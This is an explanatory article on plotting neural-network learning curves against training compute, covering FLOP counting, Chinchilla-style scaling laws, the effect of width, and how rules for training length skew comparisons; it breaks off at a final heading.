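# Learning curves against training compute when model size and dataset size both vary

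## Learning curves and training compute

A learning curve plots a model's performance against a resource used in training, such as data, time or arithmetic. When model size and dataset size both vary, the choice of resource can reverse the models' apparent ranking. Plotting performance against training compute, the amount of arithmetic in a training run, lets readers compare a small model with a long training run to a large model with a short one at equal compute.

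### The basic quantities

In supervised learning, each example pairs an input with its correct output, such as a photograph with the name of the animal in it, or a stretch of text with the word that follows. The model makes a prediction for each input, and a loss function measures how far the prediction is from the correct output, so a lower loss is better. Classifiers and language models usually use cross-entropy loss, which rises as the model puts less probability on the correct output.

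Training loss is the average loss over the examples the model trains on, and test loss is the average over a separate set that plays no part in training. Test loss matters more, because a network can memorise its training examples and still do badly on new ones. Test accuracy is the share of test examples the model labels correctly. All of these are estimates of a true curve, which Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, define as an average over every possible training set of a given size and all the randomness in training. Nobody can compute that average, so researchers average a few runs.

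A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers, each made of units that combine the outputs of the previous layer. The width, w, is the number of units in a hidden layer, which is a layer between the input and the output. N is the number of parameters, the weights that training adjusts. Two fully connected hidden layers of width w have w² weights between them, so doubling the width of a network roughly quadruples N.

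U is the number of unique examples in the training set. The network processes them in batches of B examples, and a step is the single adjustment of all the weights that the training algorithm makes after each batch. A pass, or epoch, is one full trip through the training set, so a run of n passes processes T = n × U examples, including repeats, and takes T/B steps.

Training compute, C, is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs, single additions or multiplications) in the run. For dense networks and for transformers, the architecture behind most language models,

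C ≈ 6 × N × T, with T = n × U.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) write the same quantity as 6NBS in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, where S is the number of steps and B times S equals T. For transformers, T counts tokens, the small pieces into which the software cuts each input. In text, a token is a word or part of a word.

### Three horizontal axes

Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, trace the idea of a learning curve to Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 reported how many repetitions a person needs to memorise longer and longer lists of meaningless syllables. In machine learning, the phrase has two established meanings. The first is a curve with the number of unique examples on the horizontal axis, where each point is a separately trained model. The second is a curve that follows a single run through its steps or passes. Viering and Loog reserve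 "learning curve" for the first and call the second a training curve, while Mohr and van Rijn call them observation curves and iteration curves. Both fall and then flatten, but the model has more information to learn from along an observation curve, whereas an iteration curve repeats the same finite set of examples.

Comparing runs by number of training steps can be misleading. Viering and Loog warn that the number of steps can depend on the size of the training set and on the batch size, so runs with equal step counts may have had quite different amounts of training. A step also takes more compute in a larger model. Four hypothetical runs, all with batches of 100 examples, show how the same results compare differently depending on the axis.

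| Run | Parameters (N) | Unique examples (U) | Passes (n) | Examples seen (T) | Steps | Compute (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 100,000 | 8 | 800,000 | 8,000 | 4.8 × 10¹² |
| 2 | 4 million | 100,000 | 8 | 800,000 | 8,000 | 1.9 × 10¹³ |
| 3 | 4 million | 100,000 | 2 | 200,000 | 2,000 | 4.8 × 10¹² |
| 4 | 1 million | 400,000 | 2 | 800,000 | 8,000 | 4.8 × 10¹² |

Runs 1, 2 and 3 are at the same point on an axis of unique examples, although run 2 used four times as much compute as either of the others. Runs 1, 2 and 4 are at the same point on an axis of steps. Only a compute axis puts runs 1, 3 and 4 at the same point, because they use the same amount of compute in different ways. If run 1 beats run 3, you can't tell from the plot alone whether the smaller network or the extra passes made the difference. This problem is very common in real experiments because settings seldom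 get the same number of passes.

Compute is also distinct from time. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a study of transformers that classify jets (the sprays of particles produced in collisions at the Large Hadron Collider), includes two runs of the same model that differ only in whether the software compiled the training code beforehand. The runs use equal compute and their losses coincide at each step, but the compiled run completed 1.7 times as many steps per hour on the same kind of processor.

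### From the data axis to the frontier

Larger models tend to look better when learning curves are plotted against examples or steps. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger language models reached a given loss in fewer steps and with less data than smaller ones. That comparison doesn't account for the compute used in each step.

*How to scale your HEP ML models* accounts for training compute in a two-panel sketch. Both panels show the same curves, one for each model size, for training on data that never repeat. The left panel plots loss against the number of examples. Every curve falls steeply at first, while limited data constrains all the models alike, and then levels off once the model reaches the limit of its capacity. Larger models level off later and at a lower loss. The largest approach a floor, the loss that no amount of scaling within the model family removes. This panel gives no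 reason to prefer a small model once data are plentiful.

The right panel plots the same curves against compute. Because C = 6NT, each curve's horizontal positions are those in the left panel multiplied by 6N. On a logarithmic axis, this shifts the whole curve right by a fixed distance, and the shift is a factor of ten larger for a model with ten times the parameters. The curves now cross. When compute is small, the smallest model has the lowest loss because it needs less compute per example and can therefore train on many more examples. As compute increases, its curve flattens and the curve of a somewhat larger model drops below it, then that curve flattens too.

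The lower edge of the whole family is the frontier, the lowest loss that any setting reaches at each amount of compute. (A setting is one combination of model size and training-set size.) In symbols,

L*(C) = the smallest L(N, T) among all N and T with 6NT = C.

The settings that satisfy 6NT = C for one value of C form an equal-compute slice, and the one with the lowest loss is the compute-optimal setting for that budget. Each point on the curves in the sketch shows the final loss of a separate run, planned and tuned for that length. The loss halfway through a longer run is generally higher than the final loss of a run planned to end at that point.

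Measured curves behave like those in the left panel. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, trained speech-recognition networks of several sizes on growing amounts of audio. The accuracy of a network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of recordings, and that of a network with 6 million parameters at about 860 hours. A network with 87 million parameters stayed close to the general trend beyond that point.

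The hand-over between models in the right panel appears only with enough data. In a test that needed little compute, the jet researchers trained networks with a single hidden layer on compressed descriptions of jets, varying the width and using up to 100 million examples. With fewer than about 100,000 jets, a network only eight units wide traced the entire frontier, and the curves of all wider networks lay on or above its curve. A researcher with a dataset of that size would have seen no benefit from extra width at any amount of training compute, but that conclusion would not have held for larger datasets.

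### The additive law

The most widely used formula for the whole family of curves comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

D is the number of training examples, or tokens for language models. The model trains on each example only once, so D is both the number of unique examples and the total number processed. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to measured losses.

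The first term, E, is the floor. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect predictor. In the jet study, the fitted floor also depends on the architecture, the optimiser and the choice of inputs, so it may lie above the true limit. The second term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, which would remain even after perfect training. The third is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the dataset grows, at rates set by the exponents α and β. The sum of these two terms is the excess loss, which more compute can remove.

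Hoffmann and colleagues obtained E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28 for their language models. With these constants, the law gives the following losses for a small run and for three ways of using ten times as much compute.

| Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Compute (C) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10 billion | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 0.35 | 0.65 | 2.69 |
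| 10 billion | 10 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ | 0.16 | 0.65 | 2.50 |
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ | 0.35 | 0.34 | 2.39 |
| 1.45 billion | 69 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ | 0.31 | 0.38 | 2.38 |

Putting all the new compute into parameters gives clearly the worst result of the three because it doesn't reduce the data penalty. The compute-optimal split, in the last row, has a loss less than 0.01 below that of the all-data row. Loss changes slowly near an optimum, so a moderately wrong split raises it only slightly. The figures are more illustrations than forecasts, because Hoffmann and colleagues report that their fit was looser at budgets up to about 10²¹ operations.

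Even large language-model runs meet the single-pass condition only approximately. The main run of Hoffmann and colleagues made less than one pass through some sources, such as books and news, but 3.4 passes through Wikipedia. When most of the data repeat, D no longer has one clear meaning and the law as written no longer applies.

The law also assumes that the two penalties are independent, so a larger model brings the same gain however much data there is. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi et al., 2026) tested this on two large grids of language-model runs. The additive law was accurate in the middle of the grid, but its errors grew to several percent towards the corners, where a large model had little data or a small model had a great deal. Experiments that use little compute also tend to fall in these corners. Raising the sum of the two penalties to a fitted power before adding the floor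 cut the average error by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

### How compute became the axis

Hestness and colleagues plotted error against training set size in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and found smooth, predictable curves in all four. Kaplan and colleagues then treated compute as a separate variable for language models, alongside model size and data. They concluded that most extra compute should go into a larger model, so that ten times the compute would be used to train 5.5 times the parameters on only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, took the lower envelope of their loss curves against compute, and concluded instead that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Chinchilla used about the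 same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, and outperformed it.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces most of the disagreement between the two studies to two choices in the Kaplan study, which left some parameters out of the count and used smaller models. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, partially reconstructed the data of Hoffmann and colleagues and found different constants for the additive law. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed that a popular shortcut, which fits a parabola to the losses in each equal-compute slice, can misplace the optimum even when the data contain no noise. On published runs for Meta's Llama 3, the shortcut gave an optimal token count about 60 percent higher than a direct fit of the additive law did.

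Czech and colleagues measured that error by the share of the compute budget that a better split would have saved, which was 6.5 percent. On a plot of loss against compute, this saving is the horizontal distance from the chosen setting left to the point where the frontier reaches the same loss. The vertical distance down to the frontier is how much lower the loss could have been with the same compute. People draw these plots to find which combination of model and data does best for a given amount of compute, and by how much. Either distance is a measure of how much.

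## Counting the compute of models of different width

The formula C ≈ 6NT counts six operations per parameter for every example, or for every token in a transformer. The factor of six comes from dense layers, in which every input feeds every unit. The formula is accurate enough for many networks, but its error can change with width, which shifts the curves for different widths relative to one another.

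### Where the six comes from

In the forward pass, which computes the prediction, each unit of a dense layer multiplies every input by a weight and adds up the products. This requires one multiplication and one addition per weight, so a forward pass through a network with N weights takes about 2N operations.

The backward pass then calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It starts from an error signal at each output unit and moves back through the network one layer at a time. For each weight, it multiplies the error signal of the unit that the weight feeds by the weight's input, and adds the product to a running total for the batch, which the training algorithm uses to adjust the weight. It also computes the error signals for the next layer down, which are weighted sums of the signals above them. These two calculations each take one multiplication and one addition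 per weight, so the backward pass takes about 4N operations and the two passes together take 6N.

Each weight in the first layer takes four operations instead of six, because there is no layer below that needs error signals. The ratio of backward to forward operations is therefore 1:1 in the first layer and 2:1 in the others, as the research group Epoch AI found in *backward forward FLOP ratio*.

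The formula leaves out some smaller contributions to compute. Each unit applies a nonlinear function to its sum, and *Transformed Diffusion-Wave fPINNs* (2025) counts three operations per hidden unit for the backward pass through one such function, tanh. A network has far fewer units than weights, so these operations add little to the total. Adjusting the weights takes at least one multiplication and one addition per weight, but only once per batch. With plain gradient descent, this adds 0.02N operations per example for batches of 100 and 2N for batches of one.

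Some papers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, because many processors do both in a single instruction. *Feed-Forward Optimization With Delayed Feedback for Neural Network Training* (2023) counts this way. Mixing this convention with one that counts two operations misplaces some curves on a plot by a factor of two in compute.

### Three widths compared

A fully connected network that sorts images of 28 × 28 pixels into ten classes has 784 inputs and 10 outputs. With two hidden layers of width w, it has 784w + w² + 10w = 794w + w² weights, ignoring biases (the constants that units add to their sums).

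| Width (w) | First-layer weights | All weights (N) | Operations per example (6N) | Operations with the first layer corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 100,352 | 118,016 | 0.71 million | 0.51 million |
| 512 | 401,408 | 668,672 | 4.0 million | 3.2 million |
| 2,048 | 1,605,632 | 5,820,416 | 34.9 million | 31.7 million |

The widest network has 16 times the width of the narrowest and takes 49 times as much compute per example. The w² term alone would give a factor of 256, but the first layer grows only in proportion to the width, and at width 128 it holds 85 percent of the weights. The w² term is larger than the rest only when w is above 794. Doubling the width from 128 to 256 therefore multiplies N by only 2.3, while doubling it from 2,048 to 4,096 multiplies N by 3.4.

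One pass over the data takes 49 times as much compute for the widest network as for the narrowest, so the number of passes can shift a run along the compute axis as far as its width does.

The last column shows that 6N overstates the compute by 40 percent at width 128, 25 percent at 512 and 10 percent at 2,048. The correction subtracts two operations for every first-layer weight. With the corrected counts, the widest network uses 62 times as much compute as the narrowest. The correction shifts the curves only slightly on a logarithmic axis that covers several powers of ten, but it could change the order of two curves that nearly touch.

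### Networks that break the formula

A convolutional layer, common in image classifiers, slides a small grid of weights across the image and uses the same weights at every position. A layer with 3 × 3 grids, 64 input channels and 64 output channels has 36,864 weights. If its output has 32 × 32 positions, the layer uses each weight 1,024 times per image, and the forward pass takes 75 million operations, whereas 2N would give 74,000. Larger images require more operations without adding weights. *Activation Map Compression through Tensor Decomposition for Deep Learning* (2024) gives the general rule that forward compute is proportional to the number of weights times the number of output positions. The backward pass still takes roughly twice as much compute as the forward pass, so *Exploring the Design Space of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks at Large Scale* (2016) multiplies forward compute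 by three to get training compute. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* has a table of parameter counts and forward-pass compute for other types of layer.

A transformer also uses its weights once for every token, so T counts tokens. In *How to scale your HEP ML models*, a jet contains 42.6 tokens on average, so training on one jet takes about 256N operations.

Attention takes extra compute that the parameter count doesn't reflect. It compares each token with other tokens in the input (only the earlier ones, in most language models) by multiplying their vectors together, a step that uses no weights. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, count 6nd extra operations per token in each layer, where n is the input length in tokens and d is the width. A layer in their models has about 12d² weights,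 each accounting for six operations per token, so attention increases the layer's compute by a fraction of roughly n/(12d). With inputs of 2,048 tokens, that is 67 percent at width 256 and 6 percent at width 3,072.

Embedding tables have the opposite effect. An embedding table holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up the vectors it needs with almost no arithmetic. The output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, often has as many parameters, but the model multiplies by all of them for every token it processes.

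### Which parameters to count

Kaplan and colleagues left the output layer out of their compute count. Porian and colleagues measured the effect of this omission in their own language models. Their smallest model, with three layers of width 96, has 5.17 million parameters with the output layer and 0.33 million without it, so a count that leaves it out misses 94 percent of the compute. For their largest model, with 902 million parameters, such a count misses 8 percent.

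Leaving out the output layer undercounts compute by a larger factor for small models than for large ones. This makes small models appear to use far less compute than they do and changes which size appears optimal at each level of compute. An error of the same factor at every size would shift all the curves sideways together and leave their order unchanged. Porian and colleagues fitted the optimal model size as a power of compute. Counting the output layer lowered the exponent from about 0.84 to 0.71 on one dataset and from 0.86 to 0.70 on another. Changes to the schedules and tuning accounted for the remaining difference from the exponent of about 0.5 that Hoffmann and colleagues had found. Counting attention had little effect on the exponent, because it raised the count by a fairly steady 10 to 21 percent across all the models.

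Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to language models under six parameter counts, which differed in whether they included attention, the embedding table and the output layer. Every count gave a reasonable law, and the choice of count mattered much less than tuning did. This doesn't contradict Porian and colleagues, who measured how a budget should be split between parameters and data, because a count can give a usable law for the loss and still bias that split.

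For a compute axis, it makes sense to count only the parameters that add operations. Lourie and colleagues count attention and the output layer but not the embedding table, so C = 6NT stays exact.

The usual estimate of compute can be inaccurate for models with unusual shapes. In *Gemstones*, a set of 22 language models with widths from 256 to 3,072 and depths from 3 to 80 layers, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) found that the actual compute ranged from about 0.8 to 1.5 times this estimate, depending on the shape. Along with the models, they published a function that adds up the operations in each part of the network.

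### Calculated or measured operations

Software can also count operations while a network runs, which provides a check on the formula. The jet researchers compared 256N with the count from the machine-learning library PyTorch for models of many widths and depths. The two counts agreed closely over more than three orders of magnitude in model size.

Epoch AI's *measure FLOP empirically* reports that many tools for measuring FLOP count the forward pass correctly, but that the tool it used for the backward pass counted some operations twice and missed others. After Epoch AI corrected these mistakes, the backward pass took twice the FLOP of the forward pass, as expected. It is safer to measure only the forward pass and multiply by three to get the total for both passes.

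A measured count can also include work that doesn't change the trained model. To save memory, software can discard intermediate results and recompute them during the backward pass. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting, separates the useful operations in 6N from everything the processor executes. Repeating the whole forward pass would raise the total from 6N to 8N. Two runs that differ only in this recomputation should be at the same point on a compute axis.

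### Operations or GPU-hours

Operation counts don't depend on the hardware, so another laboratory can recompute them. They measure time and money only imperfectly, as the faster compiled run in the jet study showed.

Width and depth also affect speed. The jet researchers timed full training steps on an H200, a data-centre GPU. Deeper networks took longer for the same number of operations. Small models with small batches reached only a fraction of the GPU's peak speed, because each step has a fixed overhead. Larger batches spread that overhead over more jets until the GPU was fully used. The narrowest networks will therefore probably look worse when compute is measured in GPU-hours rather than operations, especially with small batches.

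Ranking models by operations can give the opposite order from ranking them by GPU-hours. McLeish and colleagues found that deeper models needed fewer operations to reach a given loss, while wider models needed fewer GPU-hours. Their least efficient shapes, which were narrow and very deep, needed around 50 percent more operations than the best shape but over 200 percent more GPU-hours. Part of the extra GPU time comes from splitting each layer across several processors instead of assigning different layers to different processors. For other hardware, they suggest running each shape for a few steps, replacing the published step times with the new ones, and fitting the results again.

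Operations and processor time can also agree well, with a correlation of about 0.99 across models in *Getting ViT in Shape*, a 2023 study of vision transformers (transformers that process images). Operations are the better default for the horizontal axis, and a second plot against GPU-hours is worth adding when the models differ in depth or when the question is what training costs.

### What happens when only the width changes

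Widening a network at fixed depth changes its shape as well as its size. In a network with l layers of width w, the parameter count N is roughly proportional to l × w², so at fixed l, both w and the ratio w/l grow as √N. The wider models are shallower relative to their width, so a poor result from one of them could come from its shape instead of its size.

The jet researchers looked for the best shape at four model sizes, from about 10 million to 100 million parameters, and tuned the learning rate and batch size for every shape. The best ratio of width to depth grew roughly as √N, as the ratio does when only the width changes. They suggest this may be why earlier jet studies that varied only the width found smooth curves. Those models didn't have the best shape, but they were all off by a similar amount, so a frontier drawn from them would have about the right slope and a loss that is somewhat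 too high at every budget.

There is good reason not to rely on this for other networks. *Getting ViT in Shape* found that the best depth grows as compute to the power 0.45 and the best width as compute to the power 0.22, so the ratio of width to depth should fall as vision transformers grow. A family that varied only the width would move further from the best shape as it grew. The jet result doesn't cover the three-width example either, because the ratio there grows by a factor of 16 from the narrowest network to the widest, while √N grows by a factor of 7.

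One test that takes little compute is to train a deeper network with the same number of weights at one or two sizes. A network with three hidden layers of width 1,519 has almost exactly as many weights as the example network with two hidden layers of width 2,048. If the deeper network has a clearly lower loss, the wide end of the plot understates how well larger models can do.

### Tuning costs and what to report

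Researchers usually run each setting several times to find a good learning rate and batch size, and C normally covers only the final run. The trial runs can use more compute than the experiment. Porian and colleagues used 2.04 × 10²⁰ operations on 642 tuning runs, compared with 1.54 × 10²⁰ on one of their main experiments. They later found that tuning only their smaller models would have given similar values with about a fourteenth of the tuning compute.

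Whether tuning compute belongs on the axis depends on the purpose of the plot. If the plot shows how well a model can do with the compute of one training run, the axis should exclude tuning. If it is meant for someone with a fixed amount of compute and no good hyperparameters to start from, the axis should include tuning, because tuning leaves less compute for the final run. Leaving it out can make narrow networks appear to need less compute than they do, since Lourie and colleagues found that small models need longer searches. In the three-width example, 49 trial runs at width 128 use as much compute as one run at width 2,048 on the same number of examples. The clearest solution is to plot the compute of the final run and report the tuning compute for each setting separately.

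Readers can recompute the axis under their own conventions if the authors publish:

- the width, depth, and number of inputs and outputs of each model, plus the vocabulary size and input length for transformers
- the parameters that N includes, and whether a multiplication and an addition count as one operation or two
- the unique examples, passes completed and batch size of each run
- the type and number of processors, and the average time per step
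- the number of tuning runs for each setting and the compute they used.

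## Deciding how long to train each setting

Training compute depends on the number of passes, n, so researchers have to choose n for every setting. Most follow one of four rules: the same number of passes for every setting, the same number of steps, the same compute, or training until the validation loss stops improving. Validation loss is the loss on held-out examples that guides decisions during training. Each rule fixes one quantity and lets the others change with width and dataset size, so a gap between two curves can come from the rule rather than from the model or the dataset.

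### Six settings under three budgets

The table compares three rules for how long to train the three fully connected networks from the previous section, with widths 128, 512 and 2,048, on either 10,000 or 60,000 images in batches of 100. One pass takes 100 steps on the small set and 600 on the large one. The first rule gives every setting 20 passes, the second gives 12,000 steps, and the third gives 8.5 × 10¹¹ operations, which is what the narrowest network uses for 20 passes over the large set.

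| Width | Unique examples | 20 passes: steps | 20 passes: compute | 12,000 steps: passes | 12,000 steps: compute | Equal compute: passes | Equal compute: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 120 | 8.5 × 10¹¹ | 120 | 12,000 |
| 512 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 8.0 × 10¹¹ | 120 | 4.8 × 10¹² | 21 | 2,118 |
| 2,048 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 7.0 × 10¹² | 120 | 4.2 × 10¹³ | 2.4 | 243 |
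| 128 | 60,000 | 12,000 | 8.5 × 10¹¹ | 20 | 8.5 × 10¹¹ | 20 | 12,000 |
| 512 | 60,000 | 12,000 | 4.8 × 10¹² | 20 | 4.8 × 10¹² | 3.5 | 2,118 |
| 2,048 | 60,000 | 12,000 | 4.2 × 10¹³ | 20 | 4.2 × 10¹³ | 0.4 | 243 |

### Equal passes

With 20 passes over the data for each setting, the most expensive setting uses 296 times as much compute as the cheapest, a factor of 49 from the width and 6 from the dataset size. Networks trained on 60,000 images also take six times as many steps as those trained on 10,000. If they do better, part of the gain may come from the extra 10,000 steps, and more passes over the smaller dataset might have closed some of the gap.

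A compute axis plots all six results by the compute they used, but the narrow networks appear only at the low end. The narrowest network could make 986 passes over the large set with the compute the widest uses for 20. The plot has no point for that run, so it can't show whether the wide network won because of its width or because the narrow one trained too briefly.

Komatsuzaki (2019), in *One Epoch Is All You Need*, raised a similar objection to the data curves of Hestness and colleagues, who kept the number of passes over the data fixed and enlarged the model as the dataset grew. Compute therefore rose along with the data, and the improvement they measured requires more of both.

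### Equal steps

If every network trains for 12,000 steps, it processes 1.2 million images, which is 120 passes over the small set or 20 over the large one. Compute then depends only on width. This makes the datasets easier to compare, because the two runs at a given width differ only in how often the images repeat. Compute still varies 49-fold across widths. On the small set, 120 passes may be enough for a network to start memorising the images, which would make its final loss worse than the loss it had reached earlier.

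Equal steps also mean equal numbers of examples only if every run uses the same batch size. Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, tested how much batch size matters. They trained small convolutional networks on two image datasets and transformers on news text, using many batch sizes and 100 tuning trials for each. For each budget, they took the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) with the best validation result from any trial at any step within that budget.

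Shallue and colleagues found that larger batches did better when the budget was a number of steps, because they process more examples per step, and smaller batches did better when it was a number of passes over the data, because they update the weights more often per pass. On the two image datasets, where they trained until performance had almost stopped improving, the differences between batch sizes were very small. The choice of budget explains part of the disagreement among earlier studies about whether large batches harm a model.

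Processing more examples in the same number of steps doesn't always help, though. Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained a convolutional network on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 for 9,765 steps at each batch size, tuning the learning rate (which sets how far each step moves the weights) each time. Test accuracy rose from 93.5 percent with batches of 256 (about 50 passes through the data) to 94.9 percent with batches of 2,048 (about 400 passes), then fell to 92.5 percent with batches of 16,384 (about 3,200 passes). The run with the largest batches had the lowest training loss of the three, and Smith and colleagues conclude that the random noise in small batches helps a network do well on new images.

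Step counts also aren't comparable when learning rates differ. In *The Effect of Network Width on Stochastic Gradient Descent and Generalization*, Park, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2019) compared networks of several widths, and whenever they tested a learning rate below their reference value, they increased the number of steps in proportion. They also set a minimum for both passes and steps, so on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, every run at the reference rate lasted 120 passes or 80,000 steps, whichever was longer.

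In the six-setting example, the 80,000-step minimum would apply to both datasets, giving 800 passes over the small set and 133 over the large one. The 120-pass minimum would require more steps only if one pass took more than 667 steps. A rule like this prevents undertraining on small datasets, but the narrowest network would use 6.7 times as much compute as it does with 12,000 steps. Park and colleagues still couldn't be sure that their runs were long enough for accuracy to settle.

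### Equal compute

Equal compute is the only one of these rules that puts all six settings on one vertical line in the plot. It shows which setting is best, but only for the chosen budget. With 8.5 × 10¹¹ operations, the widest network gets 243 steps. A high loss at that point shows that the budget is too small to train this network, but it doesn't show how useful the extra width would be with more training.

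The dataset labels also become misleading. The widest network completes 0.4 of a pass over the large set, so it trains on about 24,300 of the 60,000 images, only 2.4 times as many as the small set contains. Raising the budget to 4.2 × 10¹³ operations would give the widest network its 20 passes over the large set, but the narrowest would then make 5,918 passes over the small one.

*Big Transfer (BiT)* (Kolesnikov, Beyer et al., 2019) found that training length can change which of two datasets gives better results. It compared ILSVRC-2012, the standard ImageNet dataset of 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, with ImageNet-21k, which has 14.2 million images in about 21,000 classes. The usual schedule for ILSVRC-2012 is 90 passes, or roughly 100 million images processed. The same budget allows only about eight passes over ImageNet-21k, and a model trained that way did worse on the ILSVRC-2012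 test than one trained on ILSVRC-2012. When models were trained for three and ten times as long, ImageNet-21k gave clearly better results.

Kolesnikov and colleagues also trained a very wide network for 90 passes on each dataset, followed by a short final round of training on ILSVRC-2012. Its accuracy on that task was 85.4 percent with the larger set and 81.3 percent with the smaller one. The run on the larger set processed 11 times as many images. A researcher who used only the standard budget would have concluded that the extra 13 million images did harm, and Kolesnikov and colleagues suggest that such pitfalls may have kept others from using the larger set. The two sets also differ in their classes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size, but the reversal came from the training length alone.

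Conclusions about width can also depend on training length. In *Revisiting ResNets* (2021), a study of convolutional image classifiers, widening the networks worked better than deepening them in runs of 10 passes through the training data. In runs of 350 passes, deepening worked much better, because the wider networks overfitted and sometimes got worse. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023), the loss curves of an ImageNet classifier at several widths stayed close together for about five passes and then diverged sharply as the networks overfitted. In an experiment that ended after five passes, width would have seemed hardly to matter.

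Komatsuzaki trained transformer language models of widths 256, 512 and 1,024 without repeating any data, and the best width still depended on compute. When he plotted loss against compute, the curves crossed as they do in the jet researchers' sketch. Width 256 was best up to about 30,000 of its own steps, which use as much compute as 12,000 steps at width 512. Width 512 was best from there to about 84,000 of its own steps, and width 1,024 was best for larger budgets. A comparison at a single compute budget would have identified only one of these widths as best, so it's better to compare settings at several budgets, spaced by a constant factor.

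### Training until the validation loss stops falling

Early stopping keeps the weights from the point in training where validation loss was lowest. Each setting trains for the length that suits it, so neither undertraining nor overtraining affects the comparison. However, compute becomes a result of the experiment instead of a choice, and two settings will rarely stop at the same compute. If one reaches a lower loss but uses more compute, the two final points aren't enough to tell which is better for a given compute budget.

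Finding the lowest point can also take a long time. Shallue and colleagues needed millions of steps with small batches, or thousands of passes with large ones, to reach the limit on MNIST, which has only 55,000 training images. They trained for up to 25 hours per configuration and still weren't certain that performance had stopped improving. Most experiments therefore set a maximum training length. If a setting's loss is still falling when it reaches the maximum, the stopping rule for that setting becomes equal passes, equal steps or equal compute instead of early stopping, depending on how the researchers defined the maximum.

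The best stopping point can vary even between similar settings. Smith and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with and without batch normalisation (a technique that rescales the signals inside the network), using batches of 64 and between 50 and 6,400 passes over the training data. Accuracy began to fall after 400 passes in the version without batch normalisation, but levelled off after 800 passes and stayed there in the version with it.

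The best training length may depend on which examples a dataset contains as well as on how many. In *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?*, Bilmes, Bhatt and Das (2026) trained classifiers on subsets of ImageNet and plotted test performance against the number of examples processed, up to 32 million. At every subset size, the classifiers trained on the poorest subsets eventually overfitted and got worse, while those trained on the best subsets were still improving at the largest budget. Random subsets of equal size gave very similar results, so researchers who vary the dataset size should draw their subsets at random to limit this effect.

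Stopping at the lowest loss and stopping at the best point within a budget are different problems, and they have different solutions. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) analyses both for a fixed dataset, where extra compute can go into a wider model or into several models whose predictions are combined. In the budgeted version, with several models, the loss to be minimised has the form

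D/τ + (PH/C) τ^(3/2),

where τ is the stopping time, P is the size of the dataset, C is the compute budget, and D and H are constants. The first term falls with longer training. The second rises, because longer training of each model leaves less compute for additional models. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best stopping time that grows as C^(2/5) and a loss that falls as C^(−2/5). Training each configuration to its own minimum gives the same exponent but a different stopping time and a different constant in front. In this theory, the slope of a curve on logarithmic axes would be correct under either rule, but its height would not be comparable between them.

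### A compute axis that leaves out the passes

Some plots have a compute axis that leaves out the number of passes over the training data. Jeon and Van Roy (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, define compute as the number of parameters times the number of training examples. They take this formula from work on large language models, where each example is processed only once. In their experiments, they trained networks with one hidden layer on synthetic data for 500 passes and kept the weights with the lowest validation error. For each compute budget, they tried many combinations of width and dataset size with the same product and recorded which gave the lowest test error.

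If every run completes its 500 passes, each run's compute is the plotted value times the same constant, so the settings in each slice used equal compute.

The plot can misstate the compute used to reach the weights that the researchers kept. The lowest validation error could come after 5 passes through the data in one setting and after 480 in another. The second set of weights would then have taken 96 times as much compute as the first, even though the plot shows them at the same compute. A wide network with few examples will probably overfit early, so reaching its best weights would take much less compute than for a narrow network with many examples.

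Jeon and Van Roy's results also don't apply to single-pass training, which is the case the formula describes. They used at most about 150,000 examples in batches of 1,024, so one pass takes about 146 steps and 500 passes take about 73,000. A network trained for 146 steps might favour a very different split between width and data. Their theory is about how much an ideal learner could extract from the data, and long training with early stopping is a reasonable way to approximate that. For someone with a fixed amount of compute, though, the axis is incomplete because it multiplies model size by dataset size but leaves out the number of passes.

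### What to charge an early-stopped run

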